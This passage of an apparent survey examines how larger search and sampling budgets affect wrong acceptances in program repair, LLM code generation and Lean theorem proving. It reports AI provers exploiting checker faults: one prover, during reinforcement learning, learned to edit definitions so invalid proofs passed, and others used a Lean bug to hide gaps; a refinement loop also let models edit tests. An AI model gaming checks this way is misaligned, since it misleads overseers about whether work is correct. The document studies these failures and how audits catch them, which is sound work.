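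Ordering candidates well doesn't make up for a much larger search space. In the largest space, a developer would get a correct patch for only 7 bugs with SPR and 8 with Prophet. Even in the baseline space, some correct patches ranked too low to appear on a short list for review. For one libtiff bug, SPR found 240 plausible patches, and the correct one was 211th.

### Larger test suites can also cost correct repairs

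Better tests reduce blocking, but running them takes time. When Long and Rinard expanded Prophet's search space from the baseline to the largest, the number of blocked bugs outside php rose from 1 to 7, and the number that timed out despite having a correct patch in the space rose from 0 to 2. In php, blocked bugs rose only from 3 to 4, but such timeouts rose from 0 to 5. SPR's results followed a similar pattern. php differs from the other programs in more than its tests, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the tests caused the difference.

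Wu and colleagues describe a more direct test by Zemín and colleagues (2025), who used small programs with formal contracts (precise statements of what the code must do). Larger test suites reduced some of the overfitting, but they could also reduce the number of correct fixes found within a fixed resource limit, because running more tests left less time for trying candidates.

Adding a test can speed up a search if the test rejects wrong patches early. A tool can discard a candidate at its first failed test, but it has to run the whole suite on a plausible patch.

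The effect of stronger checks also depends on when the tool applies them. Running more tests on a fixed set of candidates can only reduce the number accepted. If the tool uses the new tests during its search, it may find a correct patch that a wrong one would have blocked, but Wu and colleagues cite a case where this rarely happened. Opad, which checks patches for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, yet building it into SPR produced only one more correct repair. Rejecting a wrong patch helps only if the search space contains a correct one, the tool reaches it in time, and no other wrong patch passes first.

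Extra checks can also reject correct patches. Across ten repair tools, a tool's top patch for a bug was correct in 176 cases without filtering, 127 with a filter called PATCH-SIM, and 185 with a newer filter, PRISM. Automatically generated tests can also require the behaviour that a patch needs to change, if their expected results come from the buggy program.

### Richer grammars in program synthesis

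The same trade-off exists in program synthesis, where a tool writes new code from a specification instead of editing existing code. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied tools that search a grammar, a set of rules for the expressions they may write. The tool proposes an expression that fits a list of examples, and a verifier either proves that it meets the specification or returns a counterexample. The tool adds the counterexample to its list and tries again. Each attempt is called a round.

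Suppose the intended function is x + 2 and the only example so far is that 2 gives 4. With addition alone, the wrong expression x + x also fits. If the grammar also allows multiplication, x × x fits too. Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting, Ω, as the number of expressions in a grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. For two grammars E₁ and E₂ and the same set of examples Z, they prove that

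if E₁ ⊆ E₂, then Ω(E₁, Z) ≤ Ω(E₂, Z)

The theorem holds because every wrong expression in the smaller grammar that fits the examples is also in the larger one. It applies to the number of wrong candidates but not to their share, since a richer grammar can also add correct expressions. A second theorem covers functions with a finite number of possible inputs and outputs. For any number of examples smaller than the number of inputs, a rich enough grammar contains a problem on which, whichever examples the tool receives, some wrong expression fits them all.

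They also ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six increasingly rich grammars and a 30-minute limit. The task was to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats and helps prove the program correct. Richer grammars let the tools solve some new problems, but also made them fail on problems they had solved with simpler ones. For example, when the grammar gained multiplication by a constant, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 problems it could solve with a simpler grammar.

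Padhi and colleagues recorded the rounds of one tool, LoopInvGen, and compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem. The run with the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. In 67% of these slower cases, the number of rounds stayed the same, which suggests that the larger search space was the main cause. In 27%, the number of rounds rose because the tool proposed more wrong expressions. LoopInvGen found the same answer to one problem in 57 rounds and 2.5 seconds with one grammar, and in 88 rounds and 68 seconds with a richer one.

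Overfitting here slows the search but doesn't lead to wrong answers, because the verifier rejects every expression that violates the specification. A repair tool with only a test suite lacks this safeguard. In both settings, a better search order helps. When the researchers changed LoopInvGen to mix simple and rich grammars, starting with the smaller sets of expressions, it solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds. The version that had won the competition solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

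### The effect of time alone

These experiments mainly change the space that a tool searches, not how long it searches. Long and Rinard gave every run 12 hours, and Padhi and colleagues gave every run 30 minutes. PraPR searches its whole space, so a longer time limit would add nothing. Measuring the effect of time would require running the same tool on the same space with several time limits and counting the correct and wrong patches at each.

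Long and Rinard's appendix provides half of the data needed for such a comparison by listing the position of the correct template for each of the 15 bugs that Prophet repaired correctly in the baseline space. Five were among the first 500 templates, ten among the first 2,000, twelve among the first 10,000, and all fifteen among the first 15,000. Additional search therefore kept producing correct repairs, but much more slowly after the first 2,000 templates.

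For the seven bugs where Prophet returned a wrong patch, the appendix doesn't give the position at which a wrong patch first passed. If all seven wrong patches passed within the first 500 templates, the share of wrong patches fell from 58% (7 of 12) at that point to 32% as the search continued. If all seven passed later, the share rose from zero to 32%.

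## Evidence from repeated sampling of language models

The effect of budget alone is easier to measure with a sampling tool than with SPR or Prophet. A researcher can draw one set of 200 candidates per task, shuffle it, and work out what the tool would have returned with a limit of 1, 10 or 100. The model, tasks and checker stay the same, so only the budget differs.

### Short programming tasks

Stroebl and colleagues studied repeated sampling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP, and used the original unit tests as the checker. To find incorrect solutions that the checker had accepted, they ran the accepted solutions on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks.

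The share of wrong results rose with the number of attempts because each model solved many tasks almost every time and many others almost never.

The paper shows the rise as a graph, but its appendix gives measured values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ that allow a calculation. The model solved 58% of the tasks at least half the time, and 87% of its samples for those tasks were correct. On the other 42%, only 13% of its samples were correct. The original tests accepted every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under the first-accept rule, these values give the following results:

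| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted answer | Wrong share | Marginal wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 16% | – |
| 2 | 82% | 21% | 42% |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 58% |
| 5 | 95% | 27% | 62% |
| 10 | 99% | 28% | 63% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worth making, because fewer than half of the answers it adds are wrong, but the third is not. If the harm is four times the benefit, the tool should stop after one attempt, and if it is ten times the benefit, the tool shouldn't be used.

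Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best stopping point directly, without sorting tasks into two groups. They shuffled the 200 samples for each task 1,000 times and scored each result, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for no answer, and deducting a chosen penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4, the average score peaked at five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The score did not include computing costs, so the limit comes entirely from wrong answers.

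The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but much slower for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, so the best number of attempts for those models was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues say they found no intuitive reason for this. One possibility is that weaker models produce acceptances of both kinds less often. If a and b were ten times smaller on every task in the table above, the wrong share would rise by a similar amount, but over about ten times as many attempts.

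Some of Iyengar's results fit this guess. In a reanalysis of the same HumanEval data, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This can be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have a higher share of wrong answers among those accepted, because Iyengar's percentages are shares of all wrong answers. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, Iyengar's acceptance rates imply that 12% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger fraction of them.

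The extended tests are also imperfect. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks because, for every model, the extended tests rejected all the solutions that had passed the original tests, which suggested a fault in the tests. Some of the remaining solutions marked wrong were only too slow on large inputs, and others handled an empty list in a way the task description didn't clearly rule out.

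The wrongly accepted solutions were also concentrated in certain tasks. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analysed, fewer than 90% of the accepted solutions were correct, and these tasks accounted for most of the difference between weak and strong models. Better tests for those tasks alone would therefore remove much of the problem.

Code Llama dates from 2023, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o from mid-2024. The percentages may be very different for the much stronger models of late 2026, which solve most tasks of this kind on the first attempt.

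### The case for drawing more samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for large sampling budgets in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

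Their most striking result is for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues from Python projects, where one sample is a complete run of a coding agent. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model from 2024, solved 15.9% of the issues with one run each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five runs per issue with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% compared with 26.7%) and cost less in total (about $11 compared with $51).

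However, the benchmark's tests are used both to select patches and to determine which ones count as solutions. The 56% is therefore the share of issues with a plausible patch, and there was no second check to measure how many of those patches are wrong. The HumanEval results would have shown the same steady improvement if Stroebl and colleagues had not run the extended tests.

Audits of other systems suggest how large the gap could be. PatchDiff, an audit described by Wu and colleagues, examined 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had screened for quality. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests instead of only those the benchmark uses, 68 patches (8%) failed. In another audit, SWE-ABS, strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 submissions that had passed, though some of the rejected submissions may have been valid. Neither figure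 shows how the share changes with the number of samples.

Brown and colleagues report two faults in their checkers. One is that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests. Two issues, for example, involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort the items passes on some runs and fails on others. Removing the problems with flaky tests left the results about the same.

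The CodeContests tests had the opposite fault and rejected some correct solutions. For 35 of the 122 problems with known correct Python solutions, at least one of those solutions failed the tests. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that broke the problem's rules. Rejecting correct answers also raises the wrong share, because it lowers a without changing b.

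More samples help when the checker is strict. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs, using the few public tests as the checker and the full test set to determine correctness. The share of tasks solved correctly rose from 2.9% with a budget of 4 to 15.3% with a budget of 256. A budget of 1 covers one sample from Llama-3-8B. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests, so false acceptances did little to limit the gains.

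*Kimi-Dev* (2025) gives a similar result for repairing whole projects. Its model writes both patches and tests, and uses the tests to choose a patch. Going from one patch and one test per issue to forty of each raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.0% to 60.4%. If the system submitted a patch for every issue, the share of patches that failed the benchmark's tests fell from 52% to about 40%. A larger budget can therefore reduce wrong answers when the tool compares candidates before choosing one. But the number of tests grew too, so the result doesn't show what forty patches would do with a single test. The score also stayed below the coverage of the same patches, so the tests sometimes failed to pick out a correct patch.

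### What comes after the thirtieth candidate

If nearly all correct patches appear early, a tool could stop early and avoid many wrong ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The prompt contained the faulty function, so the models didn't have to find it. Each model generated 200 patches for every bug in Defects4J, the Java collection used in the PraPR experiments, and in BugsCpp, a collection of C and C++ bugs. Two of the researchers then compared every plausible patch with the developer's fix.

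Most bugs that received a correct patch had one among the first 30 candidates. CodeLlama, LLaMA and StarCoder each had only one bug whose first correct patch came after the 30th candidate, at positions 118, 61 and 31 respectively. Sun and colleagues therefore limited their later experiments to 30 candidates per bug.

The limit is less suitable for DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the four. Only 76.59% of its correct patches came within the first 30 candidates, which matches 72 of the 94 Defects4J bugs it repaired. Stopping at 30 would therefore have missed the other 22.

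Whether those 22 repairs justify another 170 candidates per bug depends on how many wrong patches came with them. For 39 more Defects4J bugs, DeepSeek-Coder produced plausible patches but no correct one. Sun and colleagues report positions only for correct patches, so the first wrong patch for each of these bugs could have come before or after the thirtieth candidate. The extra search therefore added 22 correct repairs and between 0 and 39 bugs with only wrong patches. If it added few such bugs, it is clearly worthwhile when computing is cheap, but if it added close to 39, it produced more wrong answers than correct ones. Sun and colleagues released all the generated patches, so rerunning the tests in the original order could show how many it added.

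The totals also count a bug as repaired if any of its plausible patches is correct. Under the first-accept rule, a wrong patch could come before the correct one, so more than 39 of the 133 Defects4J bugs with a plausible patch might end up with a wrong patch.

### Google's repair agent

Rates for short tasks and single functions may not apply to agents that work on large projects. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, come closest to measuring how sample count affects such an agent. They ran Passerine, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 178 bugs from Google's internal issue tracker. The agent made 20 independent attempts per bug, each with up to 25 steps in which it could search the code, edit it or run tests.

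The researchers counted a patch as valid if it did the same thing as the developer's fix, which three of them judged by hand. The table shows their results after 20 attempts as numbers of bugs, converted from percentages.

| Kind of bug | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With a valid patch | With only wrong plausible patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and threading errors found by automatic tools | 50 | 39 | 31 | 8 |
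| Tests that fail when run in a certain order | 50 | 34 | 12 | 22 |
| Bugs reported by people | 78 | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Of the 93 bugs with a plausible patch, 36 had no valid one. A tool that returned the first plausible patch would therefore have returned a wrong patch for at least 39% of the 93 bugs. The share could be higher, because some of the other 57 bugs may have had a wrong patch before the valid one.

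The share of plausible patches that are wrong depends heavily on the kind of bug because the checks differ. A patch for an order-dependent test counted as plausible if the test passed in the one order that had exposed the problem. Rondon and colleagues suggest that trying more orders would filter out some of the wrong patches. Patches for bugs reported by people were checked against the developer's own test, which was stricter and hidden from the agent.

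They also plot the chance of finding at least one plausible patch, and the chance of finding at least one valid patch, for every number of attempts up to 20. Measurements like these are needed to tell how wrong acceptances grow with budget, but subtracting one curve from the other doesn't give the wrong yield of a first-accept tool. A bug with five wrong plausible patches and one valid patch counts as a success on both curves, even though such a tool would probably return a wrong patch.

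Few other repository-level studies from 2025 and 2026 label plausible patches at several sample counts, mainly because labelling takes a lot of work. *HAFixAgent* (2025) obtained about 3,600 plausible patches and checked a random sample of 144 by hand, since checking all was infeasible. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) checked 31 patches for Linux kernel bugs and found 14 wrong, but did not group them by number of attempts. *The Art of Repair* (2025) used up to ten outputs per problem and checked 3,298 plausible patches, of which 131 (4%) overfitted the tests. It gives only one total across its experiments, so the figure doesn't show whether the tenth output was more likely to overfit than the first.

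Archived results are hard to use. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that many plausible patches in repair archives have never been reviewed, and that papers often count these as incorrect. If a larger budget produces more patches than people have time to review, counting the unreviewed ones as incorrect makes the share of incorrect patches appear to rise with budget even when it doesn't.

Language models could do more of the labelling. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) took eight samples per task, used two families of models to look for wrong patches among those that passed, and required a concrete counterexample to confirm each one. When two people checked 15 of the patches labelled wrong, one agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12. Labels this accurate might be good enough to compare budgets, but only if errors are about as common among late candidates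 as among early ones.

### Refining patches against generated tests

A tool can show the model why its last patch failed and ask it to try again, instead of drawing another independent sample. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, using TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 issues drawn from SWE-bench Verified. A program called Agentless wrote a patch for each issue. Because new issues usually come without a test, another program, e-Otter++, wrote one from the issue's description. The researchers used this generated test as the checker, and judged the patches by the hidden test from the developer's fix, together with older tests for behaviour that should not change.

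With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, 229 of the first patches passed the generated test. The researchers then ran a refinement loop on the 220 tasks where the first patch had failed. In each round, the model read the test's output and other information about the code, then edited the patch or the test, whichever it judged to be at fault. The loop stopped when the test failed on the original code and passed on the patched code, or after 15 rounds.

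| Model | Accepted before refinement | Wrong | Accepted after refinement | Wrong | Added by refinement | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 251 | 64 (25%) | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 198 | 71 (36%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |

After refinement, the overall share of accepted patches that were wrong rose by only about three percentage points for each model, but most of the newly accepted patches were wrong. For Claude, refinement added 8 correct patches and 14 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong patch does less than 0.57 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Because only 22 patches were added, the 95% confidence interval for the wrong share among them is wide, at roughly 43% to 80%. Even the low end is about twice the wrong share before refinement.

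Refinement produced 8 correct patches for Claude, but the net gain was 5 issues. One of the 8 issues already had a correct first patch, which the generated test had wrongly rejected, and in two other cases refinement turned a correct patch into an incorrect one.

One of the issues came from the web framework Django, which displayed stored JSON data in Python's format instead of as JSON. The generated test used the example from the issue, `{"foo": "bar"}`. After refinement, the patch converted values to JSON and displayed the placeholder meant for empty values whenever the conversion failed. It passed the generated test, but the hidden test also included a value that can't be written as JSON and required the program to display it in Python's format.

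Feedback may not have caused the higher wrong share, because the loop ran only on tasks where the first patch had failed, and those tasks are probably harder on average. Fresh independent samples for the same tasks might have had an equally high marginal wrong share. Wu and colleagues also warn that the result applies to this loop and doesn't show that every kind of refinement makes patches worse.

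Hiding the test didn't clearly help. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, 13 of 18 added acceptances were wrong if it also received other information about the code, and 8 of 14 were wrong if it didn't. For GPT-4o the figures were 12 of 17 and 11 of 16. The loop produced fewer acceptances in each case, but more than half were still wrong.

A better test made a much larger difference. When the loop used the hidden test from the developer's fix, only 13 of 223 accepted patches for Claude (6%) and 22 of 194 for GPT-4o (11%) were wrong. The wrong patches passed that test but broke something that had worked before.

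### Feedback rounds and independent samples

Fifteen rounds of refinement and fifteen independent samples are different kinds of budget, even if they use the same amount of compute. For a given task, a and b stay constant across independent samples, but both can change in every round of refinement because the feedback gives the model information about the checker.

In the triangle program from the first section, if the model is told only that its patch failed, nothing in that feedback points to `b == 3`. An error message showing that the input (4, 3, 4) should give "isosceles" provides enough information to write that patch. The same message could also lead the model to the missing comparison between `a` and `c`. Feedback can therefore make both correct and wrong acceptances more likely, and the share of acceptances that are wrong depends on which grows faster.

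Fifteen candidates have a 14% chance of including at least one wrong acceptance if b stays at 1%, but a 72% chance if b rises by one percentage point per round, from 1% to 15%. These values of b are invented, but they show why a value measured on independent samples can't be used to predict the result of a feedback loop.

Refinement can also add acceptances by changing the test, which independent sampling against a fixed test cannot do. In Ahmed and colleagues' refinement loop, the model could edit the generated test as well as the patch. Of Claude's 22 added acceptances, 18 came from editing only the patch, 3 from editing only the test and 1 from editing both. For GPT-4o, the numbers were 16, 2 and 4.

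Most coding agents use both kinds of budget. Passerine's 20 attempts were independent, but each one involved an average of 16 to 20 calls to the model, depending on the kind of bug, and the agent could run tests along the way. A count of 20 samples leaves out this feedback. Raising the limit from 20 attempts to 40 would not change each attempt's chances of a correct or wrong result, but raising the limit from 25 steps to 50 could.

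An experiment could separate the effect of feedback from the difficulty of the remaining tasks by comparing rounds of refinement with fresh patches on the 220 tasks that Claude's first patch failed. Both methods would get the same number of tokens and use the same fixed test. The hidden tests would then show which method had the higher marginal wrong share.

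## Wrong acceptances in proof search

Repair tools return wrong patches because tests are incomplete. Wrong acceptances can also occur in proof search, even though a sound kernel rejects every invalid proof, whether the prover makes one attempt or a million. A longer search may therefore have drawbacks beyond the extra computing time.

This is true of the kernel, but the kernel only checks that a proof establishes a formal statement from the available axioms. The statement may not mean what people intended, the axioms may contradict each other, or the scripts around the kernel may count a proof that the kernel never certified. A larger budget affects these faults in different ways.

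| Fault | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is false | None, because the prover never proves it |
| The statement is weaker than intended | Little after the first attempts, because weak statements are usually easy to prove |
| The axioms contradict each other | More time to find the contradiction, from which any statement follows |
| The scripts accept some incomplete proofs | More wrong acceptances if the model writes such proofs, none if it doesn't |

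### Misformalised benchmark problems

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They wrote programs that scan formal statements for common mistakes and ran them on 13 released versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. The programs raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, they also produced machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample to the statement or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other.

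The count of 398 defects is not an error rate for the benchmarks. Several versions contain the same problems, so the count includes some defects more than once, and 199 of the 398 are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file asserts a fact without proof, and a prover can cite it. The count also leaves out mistakes that only a reader of the original problem would notice.

Some mistakes make a statement impossible to prove. One competition problem in CombiBench is to prove that the pairs among 997 points have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first Lean version left out the condition that the points are distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false.

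Other mistakes make the task easier. One Olympiad problem in miniF2F requires proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and finding when equality holds. Several Lean versions omit the second part.

Statements with contradictory assumptions are the easiest to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N places and no sooner. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period but did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero is always a period, and the assumptions can't all be true. A prover only needs to derive the contradiction, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

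To see how defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 unprovable problems and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, two language models trained to write Lean proofs, solved none of the original versions but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones, respectively. Unprovable statements therefore lower a prover's score but never produce a wrong acceptance.

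Weakened statements instead raise the share of problems solved. On a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements, the provers solved a smaller share. The two kinds of mistake can partly cancel out, so a benchmark score can look reasonable even if many of the problems are faulty.

If the weakened statements are easier to prove than the faithful ones, a prover solves most of them within a few attempts, and a larger budget mainly adds proofs of faithful statements. The share of wrong acceptances then falls as the budget grows, as in the earlier example with 90 faithful statements and 10 trivial ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues didn't compare budgets, so their results can't confirm this.

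### Erdős problem 124

The informal problem can also be wrong before anyone translates it into Lean. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Tom Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover Aristotle on a Lean version of problem 124, and it found a proof within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as saying he believed the Lean statement was faithful to a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key condition. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Aristotle had therefore solved an easier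 problem than the one Erdős had in mind.

The Lean community quickly saw the risk. In Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked for someone who knew the problem to first confirm that the statement was right.

The proof settles the problem as written but not as Erdős intended it, so whether it counts as a wrong acceptance depends on what the user wanted. Cases like this are likely to be common when someone runs a prover on a long list of open problems. Misstated problems can be much easier than the rest, so the first few problems solved may include many of them even if they are rare in the list.

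### A gap that the scripts missed

Lean users often write a placeholder for a step they plan to prove later. Lean accepts such a proof provisionally and gives a warning, and the scripts that score provers normally reject any proof with a placeholder. In versions of Lean before 4.20, however, a bug let one tactic leave a gap without triggering the warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the proofs claimed for the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models relied on this bug.

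*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) mainly compares two ways of searching for proofs with the same language model, but it also measures how many such proofs appear at different budgets.

In plain sampling, the model writes complete proofs independently. In the tree search, the model first suggests a next step for the proof in plain English and rates how useful that step would be. It then writes complete proofs that follow the plan so far. The search extends the plans that have the best ratings and the most proofs that compile. The model makes 16 suggestions per problem and writes two complete proofs for each when the budget is 32 attempts, or eight when it is 128.

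Bodla and Yang tested both methods on PutnamBench, which has 659 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. They used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled. A hidden gap appears in this list as a special axiom. The table gives the number of problems counted as solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B before and after this audit.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed | Wrong share | Wrong yield |
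|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 44% | 1.2% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41% | 1.7% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 | 43% | 2.9% |

With plain sampling, quadrupling the budget seemed to solve five more problems, but the number with a genuine proof rose by only one. The marginal wrong share is 80% (4 of 5). For tree search it is 47% (8 of 17), because the larger budget added nine genuine solutions and eight wrong ones. If a wrong proof does as much harm as a genuine one does good, the larger budget was barely worthwhile for tree search and not worthwhile for plain sampling.

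These figures are very uncertain because each comes from a single run. For plain sampling, the 95% confidence interval for the wrong share is roughly 13% to 58% with 32 attempts and 25% to 66% with 128, so the true share may not have risen. The marginal figures are also differences between totals, and a run with 128 attempts doesn't necessarily solve every problem that a separate run with 32 solved.

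The wrong yield only about doubled for both methods when the budget quadrupled. If every problem had the same small chance of a wrong acceptance on each attempt, the yield would have nearly quadrupled. The chance probably differs a lot between problems, so the first 32 attempts would already find many of the problems where the model tends to leave a gap.

As with the repair results, the shares of wrong acceptances may be lower than they would be for a tool that stops at the first accepted candidate, because both methods used their whole budget even after finding a proof.

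### Did tree search cause the wrong proofs?

Tree search produced more than twice as many wrong solutions as plain sampling at both budgets. Bodla and Yang don't attribute this to the search method, but they say the method could produce more wrong solutions from a model that already writes them.

Tree search could plausibly make more attempts with plans that lead to incomplete proofs, because it favours plans whose proofs compile, and a proof with a hidden gap compiles too. But it also found far more genuine proofs, and with 128 attempts the two methods had almost the same share of wrong acceptances. Tree search may instead be better at getting the model to write proofs that compile, whether or not they are complete.

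Repeated runs would help to separate these explanations, as would a version of the search that audits each proof before giving its plan any credit. If the share of wrong proofs among those that compile stayed the same in that version, the credit given to incomplete proofs would not be the cause.

Across the three provers that Bodla and Yang tested, tree search also used about a third fewer tokens than plain sampling for the same number of attempts. The saving came from the model writing less per attempt when it had a plan to follow. With the DeepSeek model, 32 attempts took about 215,000 tokens in tree search, including planning and rating, and about 322,000 in plain sampling. These counts are averages over five runs, but the PutnamBench results come from one, so the saving on PutnamBench may be different.

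Tree search therefore found more genuine proofs and more wrong ones, probably with fewer tokens. Comparing the methods at equal token counts would make both differences larger.

### The same fault with other provers

The audit removed no proofs by the other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, on any benchmark or budget. On PutnamBench, the Goedel model solved 18 problems with 32 attempts and 22 with 128 when using plain sampling, and 26 and 36 when using tree search.

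The scripts and the version of Lean were the same for every model, so the fault was present for all of them. A larger budget can produce wrong acceptances only if the model writes a proof that triggers the fault.

An audit can't show that a model will never write such a proof, though. Even if all 36 of the Goedel model's solutions are genuine, the true share of wrong solutions in that setting could be as high as about 8%, at a 95% confidence limit. A rare pattern might also appear only after thousands of attempts.

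Wrong acceptances depend on the problems as well as the model. The DeepSeek model produced wrong solutions only on PutnamBench. On one set of 200 graduate physics problems, it wrote something resembling the known pattern for only one problem, and none of those attempts compiled. Bodla and Yang suggest that the model lacked enough knowledge of the physics definitions to complete a proof that used the fault.

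The wrong share ranged from zero to over 40% in this experiment, so a share measured for one prover on one benchmark is a poor guide to the share for a different prover or benchmark, even with the same checker.

### Training a prover against a faulty checker

Provers such as these learn partly by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to write the kind of proof that the checker accepts. If the checker has a flaw, training can teach the model to exploit it.

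*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports wrong acceptances during the training of a prover with 560 billion parameters. The share of accepted proofs surged at around the 80th training step. The team's scripts checked that each file compiled and still contained the original theorem. But the model could edit everything else in the file, including the definitions and commands that the theorem relied on, and it had learned to get invalid proofs accepted this way.

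The team wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole file for forbidden changes. They then resumed training from step 80 with the new check. To measure the difference, they had a model from each training run write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Check | Accepted, model trained with the old checks (step 100) | Accepted, model trained with the new check (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
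| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| It also contains the original theorem | 999 | 702 |
| It also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

The first model was nearly perfect by the old checks, which accepted 999 of its proofs. If the stricter check makes no mistakes, 713 of those proofs (71%) were wrong. The old checks accepted 702 proofs from the model trained with the stricter check, and 203 of those (29%) were wrong. That model also wrote more correct proofs, 499 compared with 286.

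More attempts per problem can't explain the difference, because both models were given the same 1,024 cases. Training with the faulty checks raised the chance that an attempt leads to a wrong acceptance (b in the earlier formulas) to about 70%. With the new check, b was about 20%. Training can change b but independent sampling doesn't, so the number of training steps is a separate kind of budget, and a much more dangerous one if the checker is faulty.

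Fixing the checker didn't completely remove the problem from the model. Under the old checks, nearly three in ten accepted proofs from the repaired model would still be wrong.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any fault that increases their reward. Bodla and Yang's results don't fully support this. The developers of the Goedel and Kimina models also used reinforcement learning, yet neither model produced a proof that relied on the placeholder fault. Whether a model learns to exploit a particular fault probably depends on how often it happens to trigger that fault early in training, since it can only be rewarded for what it tries.

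### Auditing a proof's axioms

An easy way to catch some of these errors is to have Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. A typical proof depends on at most three standard axioms of logic. Any other axiom needs an explanation, since it may mean that the proof has a hidden gap, that the prover added an axiom itself, or that the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Searching a proof's text for suspicious words is less reliable than listing the axioms the proof depends on. Bodla and Yang used known patterns only to decide which proofs to look at first, then listed the axioms for every proof that had compiled. If a proof contained a known pattern and depended on the special axiom, they removed the suspicious part and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

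Benchmarks can cause a similar problem if they store unsolved problems as theorems with placeholder proofs. Lean then lets other proofs use those theorems, so a prover could cite an unsolved problem as a known fact. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a Lean command that records a statement without making it available to other proofs.

*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) uses another solution. The project translates a large study of Gödel's argument for the existence of God into Lean, including 45 statements that the study refuted or left open. Benzmüller entered these as unnamed examples so that no other proof could refer to them. The axiom lists confirmed that no named theorem depends on a placeholder. They also show which of the argument's assumptions each theorem uses, which interests philosophers who accept only some of them.

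An audit of axioms doesn't check whether a theorem is the intended one. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes a disproof of one form of a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms. According to its description, the theorem is weaker than the version in lean-eval, a public benchmark, which requires many more such pairs. If submitted for the benchmark problem, this proof would pass an audit of axioms without solving the problem.

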